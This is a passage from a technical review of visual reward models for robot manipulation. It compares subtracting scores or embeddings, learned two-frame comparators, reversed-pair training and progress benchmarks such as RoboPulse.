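T is also risky as a per-step reward. Opening the drawer in 20 small steps earns up to 20, while slamming it shut in one step loses only 1, so the robot can gain reward by repeating the cycle. P doesn't have this problem because it telescopes. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in training by computing T from a clip's first and last frames. When they instead summed T over four or eight shorter stretches of each clip, the resulting encoder sometimes helped a robot learn less well.

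When comparing image embeddings, the subtraction should come before any step that scales them to length one. If the embeddings in the first two rows were scaled first, T would be 0.92 in the white kitchen and 0.99 in the oak one, so part of the room's influence would return. The text embedding also has to represent a change. Original CLIP learned to match sentences with pictures, so there is no particular reason to expect its embedding of "open the drawer" to point in the direction of a change. If CLIP isn't trained further, the difference between its embeddings of "an open drawer" and "a shut drawer" is a more sensible target.

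### What the DecisionNCE experiments tested

One result in the paper seems to be direct evidence that training can remove the scene. Li and colleagues measured how similar the embeddings of the first frames of 100 kitchen videos were to one another. They compared their two variants, P and T, with LIV, an earlier model that also starts from CLIP but matches only a video's final image with its description. The average similarity was 0.08 for LIV, 0.44 for P and 0.96 for T. Li and colleagues consider high similarity desirable because it is hard to tell from the first frame which task will follow. On that reading, T gives the first frames nearly the same embedding, however different the kitchens look.

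A result in an appendix undermines this interpretation. Unmodified CLIP scores 0.99 on the same measure, and CLIP certainly encodes what a kitchen looks like. Li and colleagues call the comparison with CLIP not meaningful, because CLIP does not align images and text at the level of tasks and was trained on far more data. That may be a good reason not to rank the models by this number, but a model can still score very high without removing the scene.

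Both figures could be explained by a large component that all of an encoder's image embeddings share. For example, two kitchens with the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the parts that describe the kitchens are opposites. T's subtraction cancels any shared component, so its training does not directly push that component to shrink. P's training does, because a large shared component makes all cosine similarities nearly the same. T may therefore have kept CLIP's narrow embedding space. One could test this by subtracting the average embedding and checking whether first frames from different kitchens are still more alike than frames from different stages of the same task.

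The second experiment used the reward to plan actions in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen with five tasks, such as opening a microwave or switching on a light. A planner tried candidate action sequences in the simulator and favoured those with the highest reward.

| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.016 |
| R3M | 0.036 |
| LIV | 0.054 |
| DecisionNCE-P | 0.101 |
| DecisionNCE-T | 0.122 |

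Even with the best reward, the planner succeeded in only about one attempt in eight, even though it could use the simulator's true physics and began from a recorded expert movement that brought the gripper close to the object.

In this experiment, Li and colleagues used the score difference as the reward for CLIP, LIV and both DecisionNCE variants, P and T. T's lead in the ranking is therefore evidence for training with embedding differences, but not for scoring with them. The experiment also could not show any benefit from cancelling the scene, because all candidate sequences start from the same image and subtracting its score does not change their order.

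The third experiment put a real robot arm among distractors of random colour, shape and position. It covered nine tasks, including placing a cup on a plate, folding a cloth, and opening and closing a microwave. DecisionNCE beat the other encoders on almost all of them. But the robot received no reward. It learned by behaviour cloning, copying the actions in about 100 demonstrations per task. A small network took the embeddings of the current camera images, the instruction and the arm's own position, and produced an action. The results show that the embeddings contain useful information about objects in a cluttered scene. The experiment did not test whether they can do a reward model's job, which is to give equal credit for equal progress whatever the clutter.

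Li and colleagues also plotted the reward along individual videos, and some of these plots are more informative about the reward than the success rates. When they paired a video with the opposite instruction, such as "close" for a video of something opening, the reward usually fell, as it should. It did not behave correctly for switching a heater or stereo on and off, where the hand makes almost the same movement both times. The reward also rose and fell at the wrong times for "move drying rack out of sink" in a set of robot videos. In the training videos, things that people "move" mostly travel away from the centre of the picture, but in the robot video the rack travelled towards it. The camera was fixed in that video, but comparing frames did not remove its influence, because the camera's position determines what a movement looks like.

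### Penalizing resemblance to the first image

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use the first image in another way. They keep the ordinary CLIP similarity between the current image and a sentence describing the goal, and subtract a penalty if the current image still looks like the first one:

Φ = 0.7 × S(current, text) − 0.3 × S(current, first)

The penalty is meant to encourage the robot to leave its starting state. The first term is an ordinary single-image score, so using changes in Φ as the reward cancels whatever the room adds to it. The second term creates a new problem because it rewards *any* departure from the first image. If somebody switches on a lamp and the similarity to the first image drops from 1.00 to 0.90, Φ rises by 0.03 with the drawer still shut. An arm swinging into view has a similar effect.

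The paper's own test cannot detect this, because every step in it leads both towards the goal and away from the first image. A score that measured only departure from the start might also do well. The test uses six simulated episodes, each with four frames at increasing stages of completion, which gives 18 forward steps. Φ rose by more than 0.001 on 13 of those steps and from start to finish in all six episodes, but it rose at every step in only two episodes. The reported results include no CLIP version without the penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty helped.

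Subtracting a first frame can't recover a change that the encoder hardly registered, and this limit applies to any comparison based on whole-image embeddings. In the test, steps with large visible changes, such as opening a drawer, gave clear increases, while inserting a peg gave weak ones. The peg was only about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input, and this version of CLIP divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide.

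### Comparing the change with an expected change

T compares the direction of a change with a sentence, which does not specify how large the change should be. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the observed change with a predicted one. Its model receives the instruction and the last few frames, and predicts what the embedding would be half a second later if the task were going well. The model learned only from videos of successful human and robot manipulation. The system subtracts the current embedding from the predicted one to get the expected change, and from the actual embedding half a second later to get the observed change.

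The reward combines two measurements. One is the cosine similarity a between the two changes, which is negative if the robot moves the wrong way. The other, m, compares their lengths, and with the paper's settings it is simply the shorter length divided by the longer. The reward is

r = a × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A change in the right direction and of the expected size earns 1. Half the expected size earns 0.35, and no change at all earns about −0.3. In the noisy oak kitchen from the first table, where T gave a shut drawer 0.89, this formula gives −0.03 if the expected change was a tenth of the drawer's travel.

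Like T, this reward removes whatever the room adds to the embedding. It may also work in a room that weakens the encoder's response. If the predictor has learned that movements change the embedding less in dim light, the expected change shrinks with the observed one, and their ratio stays the same.

The prediction is the weak point. A robot that does everything correctly at half the expected speed gets about a third of the full reward, and a sensible but unusual route may get less. The length ratio also becomes unreliable when both lengths are close to zero, as they should be once the task is done and the arm has no reason to move. The paper proves that small prediction errors cause only small reward errors, but the proof explicitly excludes this case.

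Zhang and colleagues tested the reward on 400 real-robot recordings by measuring how often a successful attempt received a higher average reward than a failed one. The full formula scored 0.95, where chance is 0.5. Direction alone and size alone each scored 0.92, and leaving out the instruction lowered the score to 0.80.

These numbers need a caveat because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a robot policy. A detector that only distinguished human demonstrations from robot attempts would still score 0.93. Żołna and colleagues documented the same problem in classifiers trained on expert recordings. The paper's reinforcement learning experiment is more convincing because the robots had to learn from the reward. On two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, they reached nearly full success with Dream2Reward but solved neither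 with the progress model Robo-Dopamine.

### Letting a network make the comparison

With f standing for the network, a learned comparator computes

r = f(earlier, later, text)

A learned comparator receives both complete images, so it can do things that subtraction cannot. It can detect from the first frame that the light is dim and interpret a faint change as a large movement. It can also ignore the first frame altogether, because it discounts only what it has learned to discount.

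An early example is the small network, or head, that Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) used in *R3M* to match videos with their descriptions. This matching was part of training the R3M image encoder on Ego4D, a collection of human videos. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, describe the head's input as the embeddings of the first image, the current image and the text, joined end to end. The head is trained to score a later frame above an earlier one from the same video.

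If the head gave the first and current images equal and opposite weights, it would compute an embedding difference. The training task doesn't require this, because both frames in a training comparison share the same first image and the head can rank them correctly from the current images alone. There is little experimental evidence on whether R3M's head makes good use of the first image. When Roy and colleagues retrained several reward models on a common encoder, they left the first image out of R3M to avoid giving it extra parameters. The planning experiment in FrankaKitchen used the full head, which did worse than LIV, but the two models also differ in their encoders and training data.

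Dang and Edelkamp (2023), in *CLIP-Motion*, combine the images earlier, in the first layer of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder takes the frames immediately before and after an action and produces a single embedding for the pair. The system compares this embedding with short descriptions of motions and picks the best match. For a drawer, the sequence is reaching the handle, hooking it, pulling the drawer, and the drawer being open. The reward rises with each stage, from 0.25 to 1, and is zero for any other motion.

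To make room for the second image, Dang and Edelkamp copied the weights of CLIP's first layer and halved both copies. At the start of training, the encoder therefore responds to the average of the two pictures. Unlike a subtraction, an average keeps whatever the pictures share and is the same in either order, so the encoder has to learn everything about direction from examples. Dang and Edelkamp collected 100,000 pairs for each task, including pairs from random and half-trained robots so that the data would also cover motions that make no progress.

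On six simulated tasks, robots trained with this reward did better than those trained with the simulator's standard reward or with a version of CLIP that scored single images against a goal description. But they sometimes did much worse than robots whose rewards came from applying the same motion rules to exact object positions. Dang and Edelkamp attribute that gap to errors in recognising motions from images. They collected the training pairs separately for each task, so the results do not show how the comparator would behave in an unfamiliar room.

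An engineer can restore part of what a comparator lacks by running it in both orders:

g(earlier, later) = ½ [f(earlier, later, text) − f(later, earlier, text)]

Two identical images now always score zero, and swapping the images always reverses the sign. This doubles the computation, and the size of the score can still depend on the room.

### Signed hops between two states

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) is a large learned comparator with a different kind of output. As Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 such models, it receives views from several cameras before and after a change, along with images of the task's start and goal. It returns a number between −1 and 1, called a *hop*. A positive hop is a fraction of the distance that remains to the goal, and a negative hop is a fraction of the progress made so far. If Φ is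 the progress before the hop H, the progress afterwards is

Φ + H × (1 − Φ) for a positive hop

Φ + H × Φ for a negative hop

Starting from zero, two hops of 0.5 raise progress to 0.5 and then 0.75, and a hop of −0.5 lowers it to 0.375. *Robo-Dopamine* proves in an appendix that progress computed this way stays between 0 and 1 however many hops the system chains together, whereas a sum of plain differences is not guaranteed to.

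Because of the scaling, going from 0.5 to 0.75 is a hop of 0.5, but going back is a hop of −0.33. Swapping the images should therefore reverse the hop's sign and usually change its size, so the two-order formula above would distort a correct model's output. Errors also build up along the chain. If the comparator reports +0.01 at each of 100 steps in which the drawer doesn't move, the estimated progress climbs to 0.63. Errors that are positive and negative equally often don't cancel either, because a negative hop subtracts a fraction of the current progress, which is almost nothing near zero. With random hops of +0.02 and −0.02, the estimated progress for a shut drawer averages 0.43 after 100 steps. Occasionally comparing the current frame directly with the first one would limit this drift, since a direct comparison doesn't include earlier errors.

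The successor, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), still compares two states but adds an ordered record of what happened before and between them. Two images alone can be ambiguous. If the task is to open a drawer, put a spoon inside and shut it again, the first and last images may look identical whether or not the robot has done anything. When they do, no method of comparing only those two frames can show whether the task was done.

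### Matching the comparison to the job

For a team that already has a usable scorer, the score difference is the natural first thing to try because it takes almost no effort and is easy to undo. The other options make sense when a particular weakness of the score difference causes problems.

| What to compare | Static confounds it removes | Main cost | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Unchanged background, completely | Reacts to any movement, camera shake or exposure change; poor match for pretrained encoders | Fixed camera, steady light, narrow crop around the object |
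| Scores | Whatever the room adds to the score | Keeps effects that scale the score, including those from cosine normalization | An existing scorer that has to work across several rooms |
| Embeddings, direction only | Whatever the room adds to the embedding, and uniform scaling of the change | Loses the size of the change; can mistake noise for progress | Checking whether a clip with clear movement shows the instructed change |
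| Embeddings, distance along the instruction | Whatever the room adds to the embedding | Keeps scaling effects; needs a text direction that represents the change | Measuring how far a task has moved, after a check on the chosen encoder |
| Embedding change against a predicted change | Whatever the room adds to the embedding, and scaling if the predictor has learned it | Needs a second model; penalizes unusual speeds and routes | Step-by-step feedback where many successful recordings exist but few failures |
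| Both images in a learned comparator | Only what training has taught it to discount | Needs many varied pairs; offers no built-in cancellation | Large, diverse datasets and rooms whose effects do not simply add up |

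## Choosing frame pairs and training the model to use both frames

Like R3M's head, a learned comparator can ignore the earlier frame if the later one is enough to get every training example right. For "open the drawer", the later frame is enough if every training pair starts with the drawer shut. The network then scores the later frame alone, and the oak cabinets can affect its score just as before. To prevent this, an engineer has to choose training pairs that the network can't label correctly using only the later frame.

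### Reversed pairs in LOReL

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) introduces LOReL, a reward model that classifies pairs of images. It takes the first image of an episode, the current image and an instruction, and estimates the probability that the change between the images carries out the instruction. The network stacks the two images before its first layer and brings in the instruction near the end, as an embedding from a pretrained language model.

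The real-robot data consisted of 3,000 recordings of an arm at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. They came from an earlier project, made while a robot was still learning by trial and error, so many show clumsy or aimless movement. For each recording, crowd workers wrote a command describing what the robot had done. The team discarded recordings in which the workers saw no task or couldn't tell what was happening, which left 1,600.

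The classifier trained on balanced batches of three kinds of example:

| Example | Earlier image | Later image | Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | From the first quarter of a recording | From the last quarter | The one written for that recording | Completed |
| Other instruction | Start of a recording | End of the same recording | One written for a different recording | Not completed |
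| Reversed pair | End of a recording | Start of the same recording | The one written for that recording | Not completed |

Drawing positive pairs from whole quarters of a 50-step recording gives roughly 150 pairs instead of one. Some of these pairs are labeled incorrectly because the robot may not have finished the task by the start of the last quarter.

A reversed pair differs from its positive only in the order of the images, so static features such as the desk, lighting and objects can't help the classifier tell them apart. If it gives a high score because a stapler is on the desk, it gives that score to both pairs and gets one of them wrong. Static features can still help with the other-instruction negatives. If most recordings of "open the left drawer" come from a day when the stapler lay on the left, the classifier can use the stapler's position to match instructions to recordings.

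To test the reward on the robot, the researchers used a second network that predicts the camera images a series of movements would produce. A planner compared many series in this way, and the robot carried out the one whose predicted outcome earned the most reward. For each task, they ran ten trials with the full classifier and ten with a version trained without reversed pairs.

| Task | With reversed pairs | Without reversed pairs |
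|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 66% | 36% |

Success fell on all three tasks in which an object has to move, and stayed the same on the two in which the gripper only has to reach a position. A plausible explanation is that, without reversed pairs, the classifier could identify "open the left drawer" from the arm being near the left drawer, whether or not the drawer had moved. In a reaching task, the arm's position is the result the instruction asks for, so relying on it does no harm.

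Ten trials give only a rough estimate for each task. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If reversed pairs made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for the right drawer about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the stapler and 2% for the left drawer. The combined results, 33 successes in 50 trials against 18 in 50, are much stronger evidence, since chance would produce such a gap only about 0.5% of the time. The benefit is credible on this robot, but its size is uncertain. Repeated trials of a trained classifier also don't show how much the result would change if the researchers trained it again.

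Both versions received two images, so the experiment measures the effect of the training pairs and can't show whether two frames are better than one.

Other choices about the training data mattered about as much. Average success was 32% when the positives came only from the very first and last images, and 26% when the team kept the recordings without a clear task. In simulation, by contrast, removing the reversed pairs only lowered success from 56% to 55%, while removing the other-instruction negatives lowered it to 27%. Nair and colleagues point out that the simulated scene was fixed and that the classifier had 50,000 recordings to learn from. A fixed scene has no changing background for a classifier to rely on, but the amount of data also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the fixed scene or the amount of data explains the result.

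The stapler task also shows a problem with reversed pairs. Moving the stapler any distance in any direction counted as success. If the stapler slides from left to right, the reversed pair shows it sliding from right to left, which also satisfies "move the stapler", yet the training label is "not completed". The classifier can only fit both labels by using something other than the stapler's movement, such as where the arm ends up. The robot still did better on this task with reversed pairs, but that doesn't show that the classifier had learned to compare the stapler's positions. Leaving out reversed negatives is safer for instructions such as "move", "shake" or "turn over".

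### Pairs that one frame cannot label

With reversed pairs, a network can't predict the answer from the room, but it may still be able to label a pair from the later image alone by checking whether the drawer is open. This works as long as every recording runs from fully shut to fully open, but not if a half-open drawer sometimes follows a shut one and sometimes a fully open one, because the same later image then has opposite correct answers in different pairs.

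Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, create such conflicts by drawing both frames from anywhere in a successful video, in either order. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the network has to predict the *signed temporal distance*

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, two frames 40 apart have a distance of 0.4 in forward order and −0.4 in reverse. The middle frame has a distance of 0.5 from the first frame and −0.5 from the last.

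Suppose the network can tell from any single frame how far through the video that frame lies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and both frames are equally likely to come from anywhere in the video. Its best guess of d from the later frame alone is that frame's position minus one half. This guess accounts for half of the variance in d, and the network needs the earlier frame to predict the other half. If the earlier frame is always the first of the video, the later frame alone accounts for all of the variance.

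Short gaps make the earlier frame even more important. Almost any frame is as likely to come just after its neighbour as just before it, so the later frame alone gives almost no information about the order. Liu and colleagues choose a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In a 101-frame video, adjacent frames then make up 19% of the pairs, compared with 2% if all pairs were equally likely, and half of the pairs are at most seven frames apart.

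TimeRewarder has to learn from examples that swapping the images reverses the sign of its output. Running a comparator in both orders and taking half the difference builds this property in. The resulting comparator g must also use both frames, unless it always outputs zero. Suppose g ignored the earlier image, so that g(a, b) = h(b) for some function h. The sign reversal would then require h(b) = −h(a) for any two images, including when a and b are the same image, so h would be zero everywhere.

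If a model is built so that swapping the two frames flips the sign of its output, reversed pairs add nothing to training on signed distances, because the error on a reversed pair equals the error on the original. The room can still change the size of the output. This design also doesn't suit a classifier like LOReL, because if swapping the frames flipped the sign of its log-odds, it would give two identical frames a 50% probability of completing any instruction.

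### What the TimeRewarder experiments compared

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks, using 100 videos of successful attempts at each. At every step, the robot's reward was the predicted distance from the current frame to the next one, plus a bonus from the simulator when the task was complete. Within 200,000 steps, the robot succeeded nearly every time on nine of the tasks. Without the bonus, it made some progress but completed no tasks in that time, so the comparator helped guide the robot but did not fully replace a success signal.

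Removing the reversed pairs sharply reduced performance on two tasks, pushing a kettle with a stick and putting a ball in a basket. In both, the robot often fails to get a proper grip, and without the reversed pairs the model scored failed grasps as partial progress. Making all gaps between frames equally likely hurt performance on the kettle task and on opening a window, which depend on small, precise movements.

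Liu and colleagues also tried a version that measured progress only from the first frame and another that scored single frames. Both did worse than the full method, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the earlier frame, because both versions predicted values from 0 to 1 and so also left out the reversed pairs.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of reversal on a rival method, PROGRESSOR, which estimates where a frame lies between an earlier and a later one. When they added out-of-order frames to its training, PROGRESSOR improved noticeably at closing a window and opening a drawer, but it still did much worse than TimeRewarder on the ball and kettle tasks.

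### Progress deltas in VLAC

TimeRewarder learns one task at a time and takes no instruction. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to many tasks with a single model, VLAC. It is a VLM trained further on more than 4,000 hours of human and robot video. It takes two images and an instruction and outputs a *progress delta*, which is positive if the second image shows the task closer to completion than the first and negative if it shows the task further from completion.

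The researchers turn each pair they sample into a group of four training examples. Two show frames about a fifth of a second apart, in both orders, and the other two show frames with a larger gap, also in both orders. This gives the model equal amounts of forward and backward movement at both a fine and a coarse scale.

The label is the time between the two frames divided by the time left in the video after the first frame in the pair. Going from 20% to 60% of the way through a video covers half of the remaining time, so the label is 0.5. Reversing the pair gives −1, because only 40% of the video remains after the 60% mark. Reversal therefore changes the label's size as well as its sign, as it does with Robo-Dopamine's hops. TimeRewarder's distances are a better choice for an engineer who wants reversal to change only the sign.

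Two other rules produce labels of zero. If two frames differ by less than 1% in their pixels, VLAC treats them as the same stage of the task, which trains the model not to reward a pause. This threshold may also exclude real progress, such as a drawer opening by a few millimetres. In 5% of pairs, VLAC replaces the instruction with one from another video and sets the label to zero, so the model has to learn whether a change is relevant to the instruction.

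Zhai and colleagues can also give VLAC the first frame of the episode and a complete example of the task as extra inputs. With these, the model can estimate overall progress on the task as well as how much has changed between the two frames.

### Which earlier frame to use, and how far back

When the reward model is in use, the reference can be the first frame, the previous frame or the most recent milestone (a frame saved when the robot finished a stage of the task).

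| Reference frame | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| First frame | One comparison covers the whole episode, so errors do not add up | Lighting, objects and camera position have had longer to change |
| Previous frame | Little else has time to change | The task also changes very little, and the comparator's errors add up |
| Last milestone | Needs few comparisons, each over a moderate gap | Saving the wrong frame as a milestone affects every later comparison |

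When score differences are added up, the errors on intermediate frames cancel, but a learned comparator's errors don't, so the number of comparisons matters. Suppose each judgment has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 100 frame-to-frame comparisons, the total's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is half the length of the task. The standard deviation is 0.11 with five milestones and 0.05 with one comparison to the first frame, assuming the comparator is equally accurate over long gaps. Liang and colleagues' EVOLVE-VLA system uses the milestone approach, adding up VLAC's deltas relative to milestone frames. It uses the total both as a reward and to decide when to end an attempt.

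The choice of reference frame also affects what some instructions mean. Given "move right" and a reference fixed at the first frame, the robot succeeds once it is to the right of where it started. If the system keeps replacing the reference with the current frame, the robot has to keep moving right. On the real robot, LOReL kept the first frame as the reference throughout each 30-step attempt, although the planner chose new movements every five steps.

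The time gaps between paired frames in training should include the gap the system will use later. A model trained only to compare the beginnings and ends of videos has not been trained on frames a fifth of a second apart. DecisionNCE uses clips of random length and TimeRewarder favors short gaps, and both methods cover a range of gaps.

When labels come from time order, longer gaps make them more accurate by averaging over hesitations. Suppose a person demonstrating a task moves it forward on 70% of steps and backward by the same amount on the other 30%, independently at each step. Time order then gives the wrong direction for 30% of adjacent frame pairs, but for less than 2% of pairs 20 steps apart. Short gaps have noisier labels but force the network to compare the frames, which is a good reason to use both short and long gaps.

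Using a single fixed gap throughout training is worse than either. *UR-VC* (2026) points out that if progress labels come from elapsed time, a fixed gap gives every pair in an episode the same label, whether the drawer opened, stayed still or slid back. According to *RynnValue* (2026), a model that looks at longer sequences of regularly spaced frames can learn a typical rising curve from each frame's position, and then miss failures and setbacks. *RynnValue* therefore trains with irregular gaps and shuffled frames. The labels follow the shuffled order, so they can be positive or negative.

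### Changing both images together or separately

Image augmentation means randomly altering training images while keeping their labels. LOReL, for example, shifts, rescales and slightly recolours its images. With two frames, the engineer also has to decide whether both get the same alteration.

Applying the *same* alteration to both frames imitates a different static scene. For example, if a drawer opens in a white kitchen, making both images darker and browner brings the scene closer to the oak kitchen while the movement and label stay the same. This trains the network to ignore the scene's fixed appearance. Subtracting one frame's score from the other's already cancels anything in the scene that simply adds to the score, so this augmentation is most useful for learned comparators and for effects that don't simply add, such as dim light.

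Altering the two frames *separately* imitates a scene that changes between them. Darkening only the later frame trains the network to give the same answer as it would under constant light, so it learns to ignore brightness changes from lamps, passing clouds and automatic exposure. Shifting each frame by a different small amount teaches it to ignore movement from a knocked camera.

One can go further and pair a frame with an altered copy of itself, labeling the pair zero. The drawer hasn't moved, so any reward for the pair would be false credit. Unlike labels from time order, this label is correct even if the demonstration was clumsy.

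Altering the two frames separately can also destroy information the model needs. In a 64-pixel image, a drawer front may move by only 5 pixels. If each frame is randomly shifted by 6 pixels, independently of the other, the network can only detect the drawer's movement by comparing it with the surrounding cabinet, which is much harder. If the task is to switch on a lamp, separate changes in brightness teach the model to ignore the result it is supposed to reward. A sensible default is to apply large alterations identically to both frames and small ones separately, leaving out any that resemble the change the task produces.

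Standard augmentation also changes the whole picture at once, so it doesn't reproduce local changes such as the arm's shadow moving across the cabinet. The training data has to include those some other way.

### When the model learns to reward time passing

TimeRewarder and VLAC get their labels from the order of frames in successful videos, which saves a lot of manual work. But the model can also learn to reward other changes that usually happen in the same order, such as the arm leaving its resting position or its shadow crossing the cabinet, because they predict the labels just as well as the drawer's movement does.

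Reversed pairs can't prevent this because they reverse the shadow along with the drawer. The shadow's arrival is paired with a positive label and its departure with a negative one, so its movement still predicts the label. Training on reversed pairs therefore stops the model from using static confounds but reinforces its use of time-varying confounds that follow a regular pattern.

It helps to include pairs that run forward in time but earn no credit. LOReL has many, because its negative examples include ordinary recordings played forward and paired with a different instruction. If the arm leaves its resting position in all of them, that movement can't be enough for a high score. Mismatched instructions provide such examples in only 5% of VLAC's training pairs, although near-identical frames also add some labels of zero. TimeRewarder has none, since every forward pair in its data has a positive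 label. However, Liu and colleagues show one failed attempt in which a robot made window-opening movements in mid-air, and TimeRewarder gave little credit until there was real contact. This is encouraging, but it is a single recording that they selected as an illustration.

Backward video is also a poor imitation of real failure. Liang and colleagues note that a model trained on rewound videos learns to give backward playback a lower score, whereas a real failure, such as a robot dropping an object, appears in video that plays forward. When a video of a robot opening a drawer is reversed, the drawer closes with the gripper still on its handle, so the reversed pairs don't show what it looks like when a drawer slips from the gripper and rolls shut.

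Time order can also give one image two conflicting labels. Suppose the task is to open a drawer and put something inside. The arm may look the same when it reaches for the handle as when it withdraws at the end. Liu and colleagues give an example where such a view occurs four steps before the goal and again one step before it. A model given only that image learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps, which is wrong both times. They suggest giving the model a short history of frames instead of each single image.

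Some newer methods rely less on elapsed time. *UR-VC* finds similar images in other episodes and uses them to correct the time-based labels, so that one person's long pause has less influence. In a test on real cloth-folding demonstrations, 98% of the frames that mattered for the task had a close match in another episode, so the method had images to compare. However, similar images can still share a shadow that changes with time.

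*Event2Reward* (2026) uses time labels only for successful stretches of video and leaves out frames recorded after the task is complete. It also trains the model to recognise rising, steady and falling progress from sequences that all end at the same frame and have the same progress label, so the model can't infer the trend from the last frame alone. Other examples have no time labels, and the model learns from how progress in one observation relates to progress in another.

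A model can also put frames in the right order but misjudge how much progress they show. *HELP* (2026) compared its progress model with a general-purpose VLM that estimates progress from frames in time order. On expert recordings of unfamiliar tasks, the VLM followed the shape of the progress slightly better, but its numerical errors were much larger. A model whose estimates will be compared with a success threshold therefore needs some training examples with measured progress, such as the distance the drawer has moved. These should include recordings in which the robot stalls, slips or loses progress.

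## What robot experiments show about distractors

Training on varied pairs encourages a model to use the earlier frame. Experiments are needed to show whether its scores then depend less on the room, but most change several things at once.

### The experiment that would settle it

An engineer could answer the question with one pretrained encoder and one set of recordings of drawers in many kitchens. The background, lighting, camera position and drawer colour should differ between episodes but stay fixed within each one. Every test kitchen needs recordings that end with the drawer shut, half open and fully open, so that a kitchen's appearance doesn't predict progress. A sensor on the drawer can supply the correct answers. The engineer would then build four scorers from the same encoder and recordings, with the same labels and amount of training.

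| Scorer | Images it receives | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image scorer | Current | How strongly one image ties the score to the room |
| Score difference | First and current, scored separately by the scorer above | The effect of subtraction alone |
| Learned comparator | First and current, together | The effect of learning to compare |
| Comparator with a dummy reference | Current, twice | The effect of a larger network and input |

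Without the dummy reference, the comparator could do better only because it has more parameters. It also helps to train each model twice, once with successes and failures spread evenly over the kitchens and once with most successes in the white kitchen. A scorer that does much worse with the second dataset has relied on the room to predict success.

The test has to compare scores from different kitchens, for example by counting how often the more open drawer gets the higher score. Ranking the frames of a single episode would not show the effect, because subtraction leaves their order unchanged.

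For detecting a difference between the comparator and the single-image scorer, the number of kitchens matters more than the number of frames. Suppose the comparator gets 90% of the comparisons right and the single-image scorer 80%, with only the comparator right on 14% of pairs and only the single-image scorer right on 4%. A test with about 140 pairs of kitchens, each kitchen appearing in only one pair, would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

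Earlier experiments lack parts of this design. Both versions of LOReL received two images, as did both progress estimators in Yan and colleagues' lamp test. DecisionNCE's real robot learned among distractors, but without any reward. Three larger evaluations from 2026 address the question in different ways, but none isolates the effect of comparing two frames.

### RoboPulse and the order of two frames

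*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboPulse, a test with 1,800 pairs of observations from 1,622 episodes and 816 tasks. The model has to decide whether the task is further along or further back in the second observation than in the first. Half of the pairs show progress and half show regression, so guessing scores 0.50. The pairs cover nine combinations of robot and recording method, with 200 pairs each. Annotators kept only stretches of video in which progress moved steadily in one direction, and left out those where it was negligible or hard to judge.

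The table gives the share of correct answers for small steps, by type of recording, and the average over small, medium and large steps. People made the gripper recordings by performing tasks with a hand-held device.

| Evaluator | Real robot | Simulation | Hand-held gripper | Human video | All small steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image against text | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
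| CLIP, image against image | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| VLAC | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GVL | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The CLIP rows are for the larger of two versions; the smaller one did about as badly. The image-against-text result is especially relevant to the score difference, because the natural way to get a verdict from this similarity is to check which frame matches the instruction better, and the sign of the score difference shows exactly that. The verdicts are no better than guesses. With 1,800 pairs, 0.46 is slightly further below 0.50 than chance would usually produce. The change may hardly affect the encoder's output, as with the tiny peg in Reward-Zero's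 test.

Robo-Dopamine did best in every type of recording, but its lead was much smaller on real robots, where most engineers would use a visual reward model. Ji and colleagues write that it stays above 0.75 for small steps in every setting, but their table gives 0.66 for real robots.

Several things other than the use of two frames could explain the ranking. Ji and colleagues gave each model its usual kind of input, so, as they point out, the inputs didn't match. Robo-Dopamine, for example, could use extra cameras and reference images. The benchmark also defines step size with the same hop formula that Robo-Dopamine trained on, and some researchers worked on both projects. GVL, which prompts a VLM to rate task completion in shuffled frames, needs no training on robot data, yet it did as well overall as VLAC, which trained on thousands of hours of video.

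RoboPulse has no single-image baseline, and such a baseline could do surprisingly well. Suppose that a stretch of video runs from progress 0 to 1, that the two frames of each pair lie a distance g apart, and that forward and backward pairs are equally common. A later frame near 0 can then only belong to a backward pair, and one near 1 only to a forward pair. For g up to one half, a model that judges the later frame's progress perfectly and ignores the earlier frame answers correctly with probability

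0.5 / (1 − g)

This is 56% for a step of one tenth but 71% for a step of three tenths, so VLAC's average of 0.79 on large steps is weak evidence that it compares the frames. Small steps are a better test, and VLAC averaged 0.61 on them.

Both frames of each RoboPulse pair come from the same episode, so the test doesn't measure whether a model gives equal progress the same score in different rooms. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the background.

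### Three reward models from one starting point

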